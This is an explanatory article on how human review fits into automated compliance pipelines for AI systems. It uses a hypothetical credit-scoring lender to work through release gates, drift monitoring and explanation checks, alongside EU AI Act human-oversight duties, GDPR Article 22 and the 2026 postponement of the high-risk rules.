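# Human review in automated AI compliance pipelines: feedback loops at the explainability and risk stages, and the EU AI Act

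## How a compliance pipeline works and where people review it

A compliance pipeline is software that checks an AI system against legal and internal requirements whenever someone builds, releases or runs the system, and records the results. The main reason to automate these checks is that AI systems change often. If a company retrains a model every month, the version a lawyer approved in January is no longer the one customers use in March. There is also a legal reason in the European Union, where the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, requires risk management, record-keeping and human oversight for high-risk systems. These are systems in the uses or products for which the Act sets its strictest requirements short of a ban, such as scoring a person's creditworthiness.

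Software can do many of the checks alone, but people have to judge whether an explanation makes sense to someone who knows lending and whether a remaining risk is worth taking. Companies therefore assign reviewers to particular points in the pipeline.

A hypothetical lender uses a model to score 2,000 loan applications a day. Five per cent of the outputs, or 100 a day, are wrong. Under the AI Act, this lender is both the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, and the deployer, which uses the system in its own work.

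### From a code change to a credit decision

Suppose a developer at the lender changes how the model treats income from self-employment. Under continuous integration, which most software teams use for such changes, the developer merges the change into the shared code, and software immediately rebuilds and tests the program. Under continuous deployment, a change that passes the tests then goes live automatically. MLOps, short for machine learning operations, extends both practices to systems whose behaviour depends on data as well as code. The lender needs MLOps because its model can get worse while the code stays the same. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) points out that a shift in the data can degrade a model while the usual readings, such as processor load and memory, look normal.

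The pipeline starts with the data. *AI Application Operations* (Jönsson, Tiger and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews and workshops with mostly Swedish companies and agencies, describes the usual checks. Software confirms that every column is present and of the right type, that values fall in the expected range, and that averages and class proportions have not changed much. If a data supplier began to report yearly income instead of monthly income, the lender's run would stop here. The software records the version of the dataset and the result of each check. At this stage, people still decide whether the model should learn the world as it is, including past discrimination, or as it should be under the law and company principles. The paper calls this question data alignment.

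Next the software trains the model and records the code version, the data version, the settings and the finished model. In some of the designs that Nirujan and colleagues describe, the software also computes a hash of each item (a short string that changes if the file changes) and combines the hashes into one value. An auditor can then check whether the model in use is the approved one.

The software next evaluates the new model by running it on past applications for which the lender knows the right answer, and records the error rate overall and for each group of applicants. It then produces explanations and stores them for a sample of cases. These are typically feature attributions, which score how much each input contributed to an output. For the risk assessment, the software compares all these results with limits the lender has set and updates a list of possible harms, with the likelihood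 and severity of each and the measures against it. Most of what the software produces at the explanation and risk steps is for a person to interpret.

The change now reaches the release gate. A gate is a point where the pipeline approves a release, holds it or sends it to a person, depending on the checks. Engineers usually write its conditions as policy-as-code, that is, as rules that a computer can evaluate as passed or failed; Open Policy Agent is a common program for the purpose. In ordinary words, and with invented limits, the lender's rule might read:

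```
release only if
    all data checks passed
    and error rate is at most 6%
    and largest gap in error rate between groups is at most 2 points
    and explanation report is on file
    and no high risk is still open
    and the approver is not the developer
```

Software can look up the answer to every line. In a design by Butt and colleagues, one of those that Nirujan and colleagues reviewed, the gate blocks the release if evidence is missing. The run produces an evidence bundle, the files from which an auditor can reconstruct what the pipeline checked and who decided what.

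The rule checks only that an explanation report exists and that a second person signed. It would still pass if the report were nonsense and the second person had not opened it. Somebody also had to choose the two points, because a principle such as fairness does not specify which metric to watch or at what value to step in. Nirujan and colleagues call this the policy-to-code gap.

After release, monitoring software looks for drift, a change in the system's inputs, outputs or performance since its assessment. One common measure, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If 40% of the applicants in the training data earned under €2,000 a month and 55% of this week's applicants do, the gap at that point is 0.15. Monitoring is usually fast enough. Reda and colleagues, in another of the reviewed studies, report a phishing detector that identified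 drift within 18 seconds while answering 2,300 requests a second. But a lender must wait months to see whether a loan goes bad, and it never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. Nirujan and colleagues describe a similar problem in medicine, where doctors act on a warning and prevent the event that would have confirmed it.

Pipelines vary in how much runs unattended. Jönsson and colleagues use a Microsoft scale with five levels. At level 2, training is automatic but people still release models by hand; at level 3, releases are automatic too; at level 4, the system retrains continuously. As a company automates more, it loses the points at which someone would have looked at a new model anyway, so it has to add reviews deliberately, and early. Practitioners told Jönsson and colleagues of a "compliance-last bottleneck", where lawyers first see a system at deployment and the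 team must redo finished work.

### Release review and output review

The phrase "human review" can refer to release review, in which people examine a new or changed system before it goes into use, or output review, in which they examine individual outputs of a system in use. People can easily offer evidence of one as proof of the other.

At the lender, release review and output review have little in common. A release reviewer sees perhaps one new version of the model a month, has days to review it, and works from error rates and samples. The reviewer can see that the model is wrong 5% of the time, and may accept that, but cannot tell which of tomorrow's applicants will be among the 100 it gets wrong. A credit officer doing output review has one applicant's file and a few minutes. The officer can correct a wrong decision about that applicant by overriding the model (disregarding or reversing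 its output), but is unlikely to notice from single files that the model underrates self-employed people as a group.

Some of the confusion comes from official vocabulary. The expert group behind the European Commission's 2019 ethics guidelines, as quoted in *Human Agency and Oversight*, used "human-on-the-loop" for both intervention during the design cycle and monitoring of the system in operation. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the EDPS, the data protection supervisor for the EU's own institutions, distinguishes the two. It accepts that oversight can happen before deployment, but rates real-time oversight as potentially the most consequential, because a person can still step in before an output takes effect. That is plainly right for a single applicant, but less clear for an error that the model repeats in every similar case, since one good decision at release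 would spare the credit officers hundreds of overrides.

Release review needs an owner. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a text for teams whose AI agents write software, recommends steps that also suit compliance pipelines. They are finding the decision that turns proposed work into an outside effect, naming the person who owns it, listing the claims that person must establish, and attaching a test to each claim that allows one. The remaining claims need expert judgment. It also warns against counting an explanation as evidence unless the explanation makes some check possible. Mastercard applies review earlier, according to the *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework*, a guide for companies that Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission issued in 2020. Staff give each proposed AI project a risk score. High-risk projects go to a council that includes the chief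 data, privacy and information security officers, and low-risk projects go straight to model development.

### In, on and over the loop

Descriptions of output review usually place the human "in", "on" or "over" the loop. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces "human in the loop" to three traditions that gave the human different roles: aviation, where the human prevents accidents; autonomous weapons, where the human authorises an attack; and machine learning, where the human's answers become training data.

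*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the common definitions of three human review roles and describes how each fails. A person in the loop approves every decision but starts to rubber-stamp under a heavy caseload. A person on the loop monitors the system and steps in on exceptions, but their attention fades. A person over the loop sets objectives and reviews aggregate results, but learns late of harm to individuals. The book recommends layering these roles by stakes, for example by requiring individual approval only for credit above a certain value. The PDPC, however, treats "over" and "on" as one role.

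*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) replaces the spatial picture with a causal test, which is easier to apply. The test is what happens if the person does nothing. If no decision comes out, the person is in the loop. If the decision goes ahead but the person could have stopped or changed it, the person is on the loop. For example, a credit officer is in the loop if a lender's refusal letter goes out only after the officer clicks "approve", however routine the click. If the letter goes out at six o'clock unless the officer blocks it, the officer is on the loop. The paper adds two slower forms of the corrective role. A person may review decisions after they have taken effect, which can change only future ones, or may set limits beforehand and revise them with experience. Most of what others call "over the loop" fits under these two forms.

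Under Baum and Laux's test, an overseer stands outside the process and is prepared and able to intervene to reduce risk substantially. An officer whose sign-off the process requires is part of that process, so a company that relies on sign-offs has not shown that anyone oversees it. The same officer can also act as overseer, but holding both roles tends to make it harder to view the process critically.

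*Humanwashing* (2026) rejects the loop metaphor. In control engineering, a loop has a return path that carries a correction back to the machine and changes what it does next, and the paper argues that decision systems lack one. This is true of the lender's system as it stands. When a credit officer overrides a refusal, one applicant gets a loan, but the model doesn't change. To create a feedback loop, the lender has to build a way for reviewers' verdicts to change the system's thresholds, data or rules.

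Almost all the practitioners interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) agreed that in-the-loop review is today's default, and many expected a move to on-the-loop review, which involves people less, as confidence grows.

### Three layers of oversight

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a "deliberate human activity" that aims to sufficiently mitigate the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. "Deliberate" means that the organisation has assigned and trained someone to do it, so a developer who happens to notice a strange score does not count. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law calls for it. Oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe, so an organisation cannot judge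 its effectiveness by the number of cases reviewed alone.

The framework separates a task layer, where the AI system and its users do the work, from an oversight layer above it. Overseers repeatedly monitor, assess the risk, decide, and either intervene or leave things alone. Gaube and colleagues divide the oversight layer into at least three types. Real-time oversight halts, changes or overrides single outputs before they do damage. Systemic oversight examines behaviour across many cases and leads to recalibration, retraining or redesign. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties, such as when a compliance officer orders a hospital's model retrained. The lender's review points fit into this framework roughly as follows.

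| Review point at the lender | Kind of review | Position | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit officer approves each refusal before the letter leaves | Output review | In the loop | Real-time, if the officer can judge the case and override |
| Credit officer can block a refusal before six o'clock | Output review | On the loop | Real-time |
| Analyst rechecks a weekly sample of decided cases | Output review | Over the loop | Systemic |
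| Credit specialist examines the explanation report for a new version | Release review | In the loop for the release | Systemic |
| Risk owner accepts or rejects the remaining risks | Release review | In the loop for the release | Systemic |
| Compliance officer signs at the release gate | Release review | In the loop for the release | Compliance |
| Compliance officer reads drift reports and can order retraining | Neither, but can trigger a release review | Over the loop | Compliance |

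The release rows fit the definition least well, because it concerns risks in the use of a system, and a system is not in use before its first release. Baum and Laux also distinguish the provider's design choices from human involvement in a running system. Reviews of later versions are easier to classify, since reviewers are then judging an update to a system already in use. Even an excellent release review therefore cannot replace the lender's oversight of the running model, which is the subject of Article 14 of the AI Act.

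Information also has to pass between layers. A credit officer who overrides the same kind of refusal three times in a week should be able to report the pattern to the people who can retrain the model. Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template and filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. The hiring example revealed that there were two designated overseers and each could assume the other was responsible. The exercise suggests that the template helps people find gaps in the design of oversight, but it did not measure whether using the template reduced harm.

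### What the engineering research has built and tested

The review by Nirujan and colleagues is the broadest survey of how companies might build compliance pipelines. They looked for studies that turn principles of responsible AI into working parts of a machine learning pipeline. They found 2,590 records in six databases, removed 459 duplicates, screened the remaining 2,131 by title and abstract, read 455 studies in full and kept 29. They added 11 more by following citations backwards and forwards, and four from the 2026 accepted-paper lists of ten venues, for a total of 44.

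The two screeners often disagreed about what to include. Their Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.43 for titles and abstracts and 0.28 for full texts. Part of the low full-text figure may be an artefact, because kappa tends to be low when nearly everything falls into one category, and 426 of the 455 full texts were excluded. Even so, another pair of screeners could well have chosen a noticeably different set. The review is a good guide to what kinds of mechanism exist, but its exact proportions are unreliable.

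The mechanisms are mostly those the lender's pipeline uses: drift monitors, audit logs, provenance records, policy-as-code, gates and evidence bundles. Some designs vary the gate with the level of risk. Eraganeni's, for example, adds human approval for higher-risk models. The studies concentrate on the later stages of a system's life. The review's map of studies by stage has 34 entries for deployment and 30 for monitoring, but only one for data labelling.

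Many of the studies stop at an architecture, a prototype or a controlled experiment, and fewer show long-term use in production. Ordinary practice is even further behind these designs. Foalem and colleagues examined 85 open-source projects that used fairness, privacy or explanation libraries, and found that developers logged training metrics and performance but rarely the fairness or explanation results. An auditor of such a project would therefore have little record of those results.

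Human oversight gets comparatively little attention in the 44 studies. Many acknowledge the need for human review, but fewer specify who is responsible, how a person's decision enters the workflow, or how to evaluate people and software working together. This may be partly because the search terms covered monitoring, auditing, traceability and logging but not human review or oversight, so the search was more likely to miss papers mainly about reviewers. The finding is still believable as a description of what pipeline engineers write about. Nirujan and colleagues conclude that the field should move from a blanket demand for a human in the loop to "selective human oversight", and they list the unresolved questions: when to call in a person, which cases come first, who reviews them, what to do when reviewers disagree, and how the verdicts should affect later monitoring.

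## What the AI Act requires of human oversight

Under the AI Act, a company that uses a high-risk system must assign competent people to oversee it and give them the power to intervene. The Act mostly lets the company decide which cases they review and what happens to their verdicts.

The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists credit scoring as a high-risk use, and it remains high-risk even if a credit officer reviews the model's output before the lender decides. According to *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems*, a summary by the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission's draft guidelines treat human involvement as irrelevant to classification because it does not change the system's purpose. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, reads the draft more narrowly, as saying that adding a person does not help if that person cannot in fact overturn the output. Credit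 scoring is high-risk on either reading, because under Article 6(3) a system in one of the listed uses is always high-risk if it profiles people, and scoring someone's creditworthiness is profiling.

### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

Paragraph 1 of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires a design, including the interface, that lets people oversee systems effectively "during the period in which they are in use". If the lender's officers see only a score and an "approve" button, the lender has a problem under this paragraph, however good its officers are.

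Under paragraph 2, the purpose of human oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. This covers risks from both the intended use and misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee, especially risks that persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. The lender's 100 wrong outputs a day are such a risk, since they remain after all the testing.

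Paragraph 3 makes the amount of oversight depend on the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. The provider can build a measure into the system where technically feasible, such as a hold on refusal letters until six o'clock, identify a measure for the deployer to carry out, such as a rule that officers check certain refusals, or do both. The lender has to do both the provider's and the deployer's jobs itself. A bank that buys its scoring system should expect the seller to tell it what its staff must do.

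Paragraph 4 lists five things that the people assigned to oversight must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- They must understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to detect and deal with anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance. The lender's officers should know, for example, if the model learned from very few self-employed applicants.
- They must remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what an automated system says.
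- They must interpret the output correctly, with whatever interpretation tools are available. An officer who sees a score of 30 has to know whether it means a 30% chance of default or a place in a ranking.
- They must be able to decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output.
- They must be able to intervene in the system's operation or stop it, with a "stop" button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt. For the lender, a safe halt might mean that refusal letters stop going out and new applications wait for a manual decision.

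The duty on automation bias is the weakest of the five, because it requires only awareness. An hour of training can make an officer aware of the bias without helping the officer resist it. The list also does not seem to require every overseer to have all five abilities. The lender could let each officer override individual decisions and give the stop button to the head of credit, as long as someone with the button is on duty whenever letters go out.

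Paragraph 5 sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where it considers the requirement disproportionate. The rule does not apply to a lender that uses face recognition only to confirm that an applicant matches their identity card, because the Act treats that as verification rather than identification.

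### The duties around Article 14

Most of the other duties that shape a compliance pipeline fall on the provider. The central duty is risk management, which the European Commission's *Article 9* describes as a continuous process over the system's whole life. The provider identifies the known and reasonably foreseeable risks, evaluates them under intended use and foreseeable misuse, adds any risks found in data from actual use, and adopts measures against them. It must also test the system before release against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined beforehand. The lender's limits of a 6% error rate and a two-point gap between groups would be such thresholds. If a new version had a 6.4% error rate and the team then raised the limit to 7%, the lender would no longer be testing against a threshold set in advance.

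Article 12 requires that the system can record events automatically throughout its life. The logs must help people identify risky situations and substantial modifications, and help both the provider and the deployer monitor the system. Under the article, only remote biometric identification systems must log who verified a result. A credit-scoring system could therefore meet the literal requirements of Article 12 without recording which officer overrode which refusal, or why. The lender should log overrides anyway, because it needs that record for almost everything else it wants to do with its reviewers' verdicts.

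Article 13 requires the provider to give the deployer instructions for use. These must state the system's purpose, its accuracy and known limitations, and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups. They must also describe the oversight measures, including any technical help with interpreting outputs, and any changes the provider planned in advance. The lender writes these instructions for its own staff, who still need them even though they work in the same building as the developers. A credit officer, for example, won't know the error rate for self-employed applicants without being told.

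Article 17 requires the provider to run a documented quality management system, the written policies and procedures behind the technical work. It includes procedures for handling modifications, keeping records, and testing before, during and after development, as well as an accountability framework that sets out who is responsible for what. The amending regulation of July 2026 (Council of the EU, 2026) requires implementation to be proportionate to the provider's size, but keeps the level of protection the same.

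Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance after release, partly from deployers, and to evaluate whether the system still meets the Act's requirements. The results go back into the risk assessment under Article 9. This is the closest the Act comes to requiring a feedback loop. Overrides would be an obvious kind of data to include, although the article does not mention them.

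The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. A deployer must use the system according to the instructions and assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system and, where relevant, report its findings to the provider. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. It must also tell applicants that a high-risk system is involved in decisions about them.

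The competence requirement matters more since the 2026 amendment softened the Act's general rule on AI literacy in Article 4. Providers and deployers must now take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Under Article 26, the people who oversee a high-risk system must still have the necessary competence.

A deployer must keep the logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Six months is short for credit, because a loan may go bad in its second year. By then, a lender that kept its logs for only six months could no longer check what the model predicted or what the officer did.

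EU financial law already regulates the internal governance of banks and other financial institutions, so those that comply with it count as having fulfilled the deployer's monitoring duty and most of the quality management duty. They must still carry out the risk management, post-market monitoring and incident reporting that the Act requires, and assign competent overseers. Under Article 27, the credit lender must also assess the system's impact on fundamental rights before first using it, and describe in that assessment how it will carry out the human oversight measures.

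### Whether a sign-off before release is enough

Suppose the lender's compliance officer spends two days examining each new version of the model before approving its release, and then nobody looks at the model until the next version a month later. The lender might argue that this is human oversight because a competent person with the authority to refuse has judged the system. It could also point out that Article 14(3) requires the provider to identify oversight measures before release.

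The rest of Article 14 contradicts this argument. It requires that people be able to oversee the system while it is in use, reverse an output in any particular situation, and stop the system. When the compliance officer signs the first release, the system has not yet produced an output about a real applicant, so there is nothing to reverse. Article 14(3) does require work before release, but only to prepare for oversight that other people will carry out later.

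From the second monthly release onward, the system is already in use, so an officer who studies the previous month's overrides and drift reports before signing is doing some of the monitoring that paragraph 4 describes. This is useful, but a review on the 30th does not help an applicant whom the model wrongly refused on the 3rd.

The Act's structure is another reason to keep human oversight separate from risk management. Article 14 is aimed particularly at risks that persist after the provider has met the other requirements, including risk management under Article 9. If the final sign-off on the risk assessment also counted as oversight, Article 14 would add almost nothing to Article 9.

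The sign-off helps meet Article 9, which requires that each remaining risk, and the overall remaining risk, be "judged to be acceptable". The article doesn't specify who makes the judgment, but a named risk owner's signature records that someone made it. The sign-off also helps meet Article 17 by showing that the company followed its test procedures and that a particular person was accountable. Neither article mentions a signature, so a company could meet them in another way, but a sign-off at the gate is probably the simplest.

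Release review can help with Article 14 too, in a way that the lender's gate does not yet reflect. Under Article 9(6), testing must ensure that the system complies with all the requirements in the same section of the Act, and human oversight is one of them. The lender should therefore test before release whether its credit officers can find the override function, understand the score and halt the letters. The gate rule could have one more line:

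```
    and credit officers have tested override and stop on this version
```

### Whether a person must review every output

Article 14 of the Act requires that people be able to override an output in any particular situation, but the Act has no general rule that a person must review every output. The amount of checking required depends on risk, autonomy and context. The two-person rule for biometric identification supports this reading, because legislators explicitly required people to confirm each result there before anyone acts on it, and wrote no similar rule for credit.

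Bauer, who runs a compliance advisory firm, concludes that Article 14 "does not require that a human be present", only that a human be able to override the system. This is right about Article 14 on its own, but Article 26 requires the deployer to assign people to oversight and to monitor the system. Somebody therefore has to be on duty, even if that person doesn't see each decision.

It is harder to say how far below full review a company can go before its staff can no longer override decisions in practice. An officer with one afternoon to check several hundred refusals before the letters go out could block any of them, but couldn't realistically notice most of the wrong ones. The Act sets no minimum number or percentage of decisions to review. A lender that reviews only some cases should at least be able to explain how it chose them and why that method suits the risk.

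Reviewing every output does not guarantee compliance either. An officer who has to approve each refusal but has no time to read the file cannot monitor the model or interpret its output. As Bauer notes, a regulator can easily see that a company assigned and trained someone, but these facts are a poor guide to whether the person can overturn an output. Showing that they can requires testing the reviewers themselves.

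### When a new version needs a new assessment

Before a high-risk system goes into use, its provider must carry out a conformity assessment, a procedure to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. For credit scoring, the European Commission's *Article 43* prescribes internal control, which means that the lender assesses itself and no outside body takes part. The lender must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification", even if it is the only user. Article 3(23) defines the term, and its logic is roughly this:

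```
substantial modification =
    a change after the system goes on the market or into service
    and the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment
    and (it affects compliance with the requirements in Articles 8 to 15
         or it changes the intended purpose)
```

*Recital 128* in the Act's preamble sets a lower threshold than the definition. It would treat a system as new whenever a change "may affect" its compliance, such as a new operating system or software architecture. Under the definition, the lender could test a change, find that the system still meets every requirement, and perhaps conclude that compliance was unaffected, whereas under the recital the mere possibility of an effect might be enough to make the system new. A recital helps to interpret an article but cannot override it, so the definition should prevail. Until a court or the Commission clarifies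 the point, it would be prudent to record why a change could not affect compliance, along with the successful test results.

Applied to the lender, the definition might work out as follows.

| Change | Planned in the initial assessment? | Probable consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly retraining on new applications, with the same inputs and within documented limits | Yes | No new assessment |
| New treatment of income from self-employment | Probably not | New assessment if it affects compliance, for example on accuracy |
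| Use of the credit score to screen job applicants | No | New assessment, because the purpose has changed |
| Refusal letters go out at once, with no hold until six o'clock | No | Probably a new assessment, because officers lose their chance to override |

The hold in the last row was one of the oversight measures the lender relied on when it assessed the system. A team that removes it to speed up the service may not think of this as a change to the AI system, because the model stays the same.

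The Act has a specific exception for systems that "continue to learn" after release. Changes to such a system and its performance are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. Recital 128 describes learning as automatic adaptation, which fits a model that updates itself continuously. That description fits the lender less well, because its staff retrain the model each month and pass it through a gate. The difference may not matter much, because the general definition of a substantial modification already excludes changes that the provider planned.

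Annex IV, which lists the contents of the technical documentation, requires a detailed description of the planned changes and of the technical means that keep the system compliant. "We retrain monthly" would probably not be detailed enough. The lender should specify which data it will use, what may change, which tests each version must pass, and what happens if a version fails. It should also describe any feedback loop through which reviewers' verdicts will change thresholds or training data, because those changes alter the system. Article 15(4) has a further rule for systems that keep learning and whose outputs can return as inputs.

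A company that modifies an AI system may also become its new provider if the modification results in a high-risk system, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from a Brussels think tank. A bank that substantially modified a scoring model it had bought would then owe all the provider's duties described above. Under the 2026 amendment, the original provider must help by supplying technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing, unless it clearly specified that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one.

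### Automated decisions under the GDPR

The lender also has to comply with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, which the AI Act leaves almost entirely unchanged. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. One example in the GDPR's preamble is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

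There are three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. If the company relies on the contract or on consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A separate Commission proposal of November 2025 would reword Article 22, so companies should check which text is in force.

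The EU's Court of Justice interpreted the article in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the bank made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to a refusal in almost all cases. The ruling matters most to companies that sell scores. For the lender, which uses its own score, it implies that a decision formally taken by an employee may still count as automated if the employee nearly always follows the score.

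Guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018 set a similar standard for human involvement. A company can't avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having someone routinely apply automated results without any real influence on them. The involvement must be more than a "token gesture". The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

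Human review that is sufficient under the AI Act may not be sufficient under the GDPR, and vice versa. If a lender's refusals go out at six o'clock unless an officer blocks them, the lender may have adequate oversight under the AI Act, provided that the officers can judge cases and intervene in time. But an applicant whose file no officer opened has probably received a solely automated decision under the GDPR, so the lender needs one of the three exceptions in Article 22. If an officer read each file before approving a refusal, the decisions would fall outside Article 22, but the lender might still not be monitoring the model as a whole, which the AI Act also requires.

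Data protection duties also continue after release. *Operation and Monitoring of an AI System*, a text on law and compliance for AI, gives the example of a system that becomes less accurate in use. The company responsible for the data must then prevent harm to the people concerned, for instance by improving the model or withdrawing it from its riskiest uses.

### When the duties apply

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the date for high-risk uses such as credit scoring. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced that date shortly before it arrived. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amendment appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and took effect on 27 July. There are now two dates:

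- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include credit scoring, employment and education.
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under the EU safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices.

Many guides to the Act predate the amendment. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, for example, advised companies to plan for August 2026 unless the law was formally amended. This was sensible at the time, but the law has since been amended. August 2026 is still the Act's general date of application, so a source that gives it is not necessarily out of date, but the date no longer applies to the high-risk requirements.

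The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the classification rules, Articles 9 to 15 and 17, and the deployer's duties in Article 26. Articles 43 and 72 are outside those sections, but they concern only high-risk systems, so they should have little practical effect until the classification rules apply.

Under the amended Article 111, the Act's rules for high-risk systems apply to a system in service before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. Relying on this exemption for years looks risky for a lender that has a model in service in November 2027 but changes it every month, because the Act does not define how large a "significant" design change is.

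The amendment did not change Articles 9, 12, 13, 14 or 26. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) calls the reform as a whole more cosmetic than real and argues that Brussels mainly gave itself more time. This is a fair description of the reform's effect on human oversight, since the lender has 16 more months to prepare for the same requirements.

### Standards and official guidance

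The delay was partly because the technical standards were late. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) states that this lateness, along with the slow setting-up of national authorities, contributed to heavier compliance burdens than expected. A harmonised standard translates the Act's general requirements into more specific ones. Companies don't have to use it, but if they do, authorities presume that they comply with the requirements it covers.

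According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this presumption begins only once the Commission has reviewed the standard against the Act and the Official Journal carries a reference to it, not when the standards bodies publish the text. The first standard published was EN 18286, on quality management, which CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced in July. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, dates the publication to October and lists the other standards as still in development. A provider that wants to rely on EN 18286 would need to check the Official Journal for the reference.

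The standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, was still a draft in autumn 2026. The German standards body DIN lists 7 October 2026 as the end of the draft's public enquiry (*AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). According to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the draft sets out terms, concepts, requirements and guidance, mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. It should therefore help the lender more with designing oversight than staffing it. A companion draft on logging, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), went out for enquiry in May.

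The oversight standard could still be published fairly soon. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announces an exceptional procedure for AI standards in which, if the enquiry goes well, the two bodies skip the final vote and leave the comments for the next version. If they use this procedure for the oversight standard, the first edition may contain problems that reviewers have already pointed out.

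The Commission's guidance is also incomplete. The *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026) cover only whether a system is high-risk, and the Commission has promised further guidelines on the requirements themselves. The amended Article 96 requires guidelines on Articles 8 to 15, 25 and 26, so they should eventually cover human oversight and the deployer's duties. The Commission also has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on post-market monitoring plans, with a template. If it publishes on that date, the lender will have three months before its duties begin.

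In the meantime, Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has published guides. Its *Human oversight guideline* is about Article 14, and its *Conformity assessment guideline* has a section on substantial modification. They can help a company prepare, but following them does not bring the presumption of conformity that following a harmonised standard would.

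## Review at the explainability stage

Article 13 of the AI Act requires the provider to help deployers interpret a system's output, but does not prescribe a method. *Translating EU AI Act Transparency Requirements into Software Engineering Specifications* (Almentero, Sousa and colleagues, 2026) turns Article 13 into testable requirements, using credit scoring as an example. One illustrative requirement is that the system disclose at least three decision factors with their relative weights. Software can count the factors but cannot judge whether they are good reasons to refuse a loan.

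In *XAI-Compliance-by-Design* (XAI means explainable AI), Goncalves and Correia (2026) show in more detail how a pipeline can produce explanations and connect them to a release decision. Their design is strong on record-keeping but includes little guidance on what a reviewer should do with the explanations.

### From a pipeline run to a release decision

Each run of this pipeline has an identifier that appears on all its files. There are six stages:

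1. The software records the settings and the versions of all programs.
2. It freezes a copy of the data and records how it prepared them.
3. It trains and tests the model, and stores it with a hash.
4. It produces explanations with SHAP and LIME, two methods of feature attribution, and measures drift.
5. It collects the results in an evidence bundle, with an index of the files and their hashes.
6. It writes a decision dossier, a short file that contains the release decision, the reasons for it and pointers to the evidence.

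Policy-as-code then determines whether the new version can go into use. Goncalves and Correia call each of their six checks a gate, but in the lender's pipeline the checks would be six conditions at the one release gate.

| Check | What the software verifies | If the check fails |
|---|---|---|
| G1: Completeness | All required files exist | Hold |
| G2: Lineage | The files belong to the same run and the links between them work | Hold |
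| G3: Integrity | The files match their hashes | Escalate |
| G4: Drift | Drift is within limits, and the limits are on record | Hold or escalate |
| G5: Explanations | The promised explanations exist and people can retrieve them | Hold |
| G6: Legal coverage | Enough of the listed legal duties have evidence | Hold or approve with conditions |

If all six checks pass, the outcome is "approve". "Hold" blocks the release until someone fixes the problem, for example by supplying a missing file. "Escalate" is for more serious problems, such as a stored model that no longer matches its hash. The team must then rerun the pipeline and handle the mismatch as an incident. The design does not specify who receives an escalated run, so the lender would have to name someone.

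The full title of G5 is "explanation availability and suitability", but it checks only availability, as does the line on explanations in the lender's own gate rule. The lender's credit specialist should therefore read the explanation report after stage 4, and the pipeline should not write "approve" in the dossier until the specialist has given a verdict. The dossier already has fields for human review, the approver's identity and the reason for any override. For contested or high-risk decisions, Goncalves and Correia add a separate override record, which the dossier links to.

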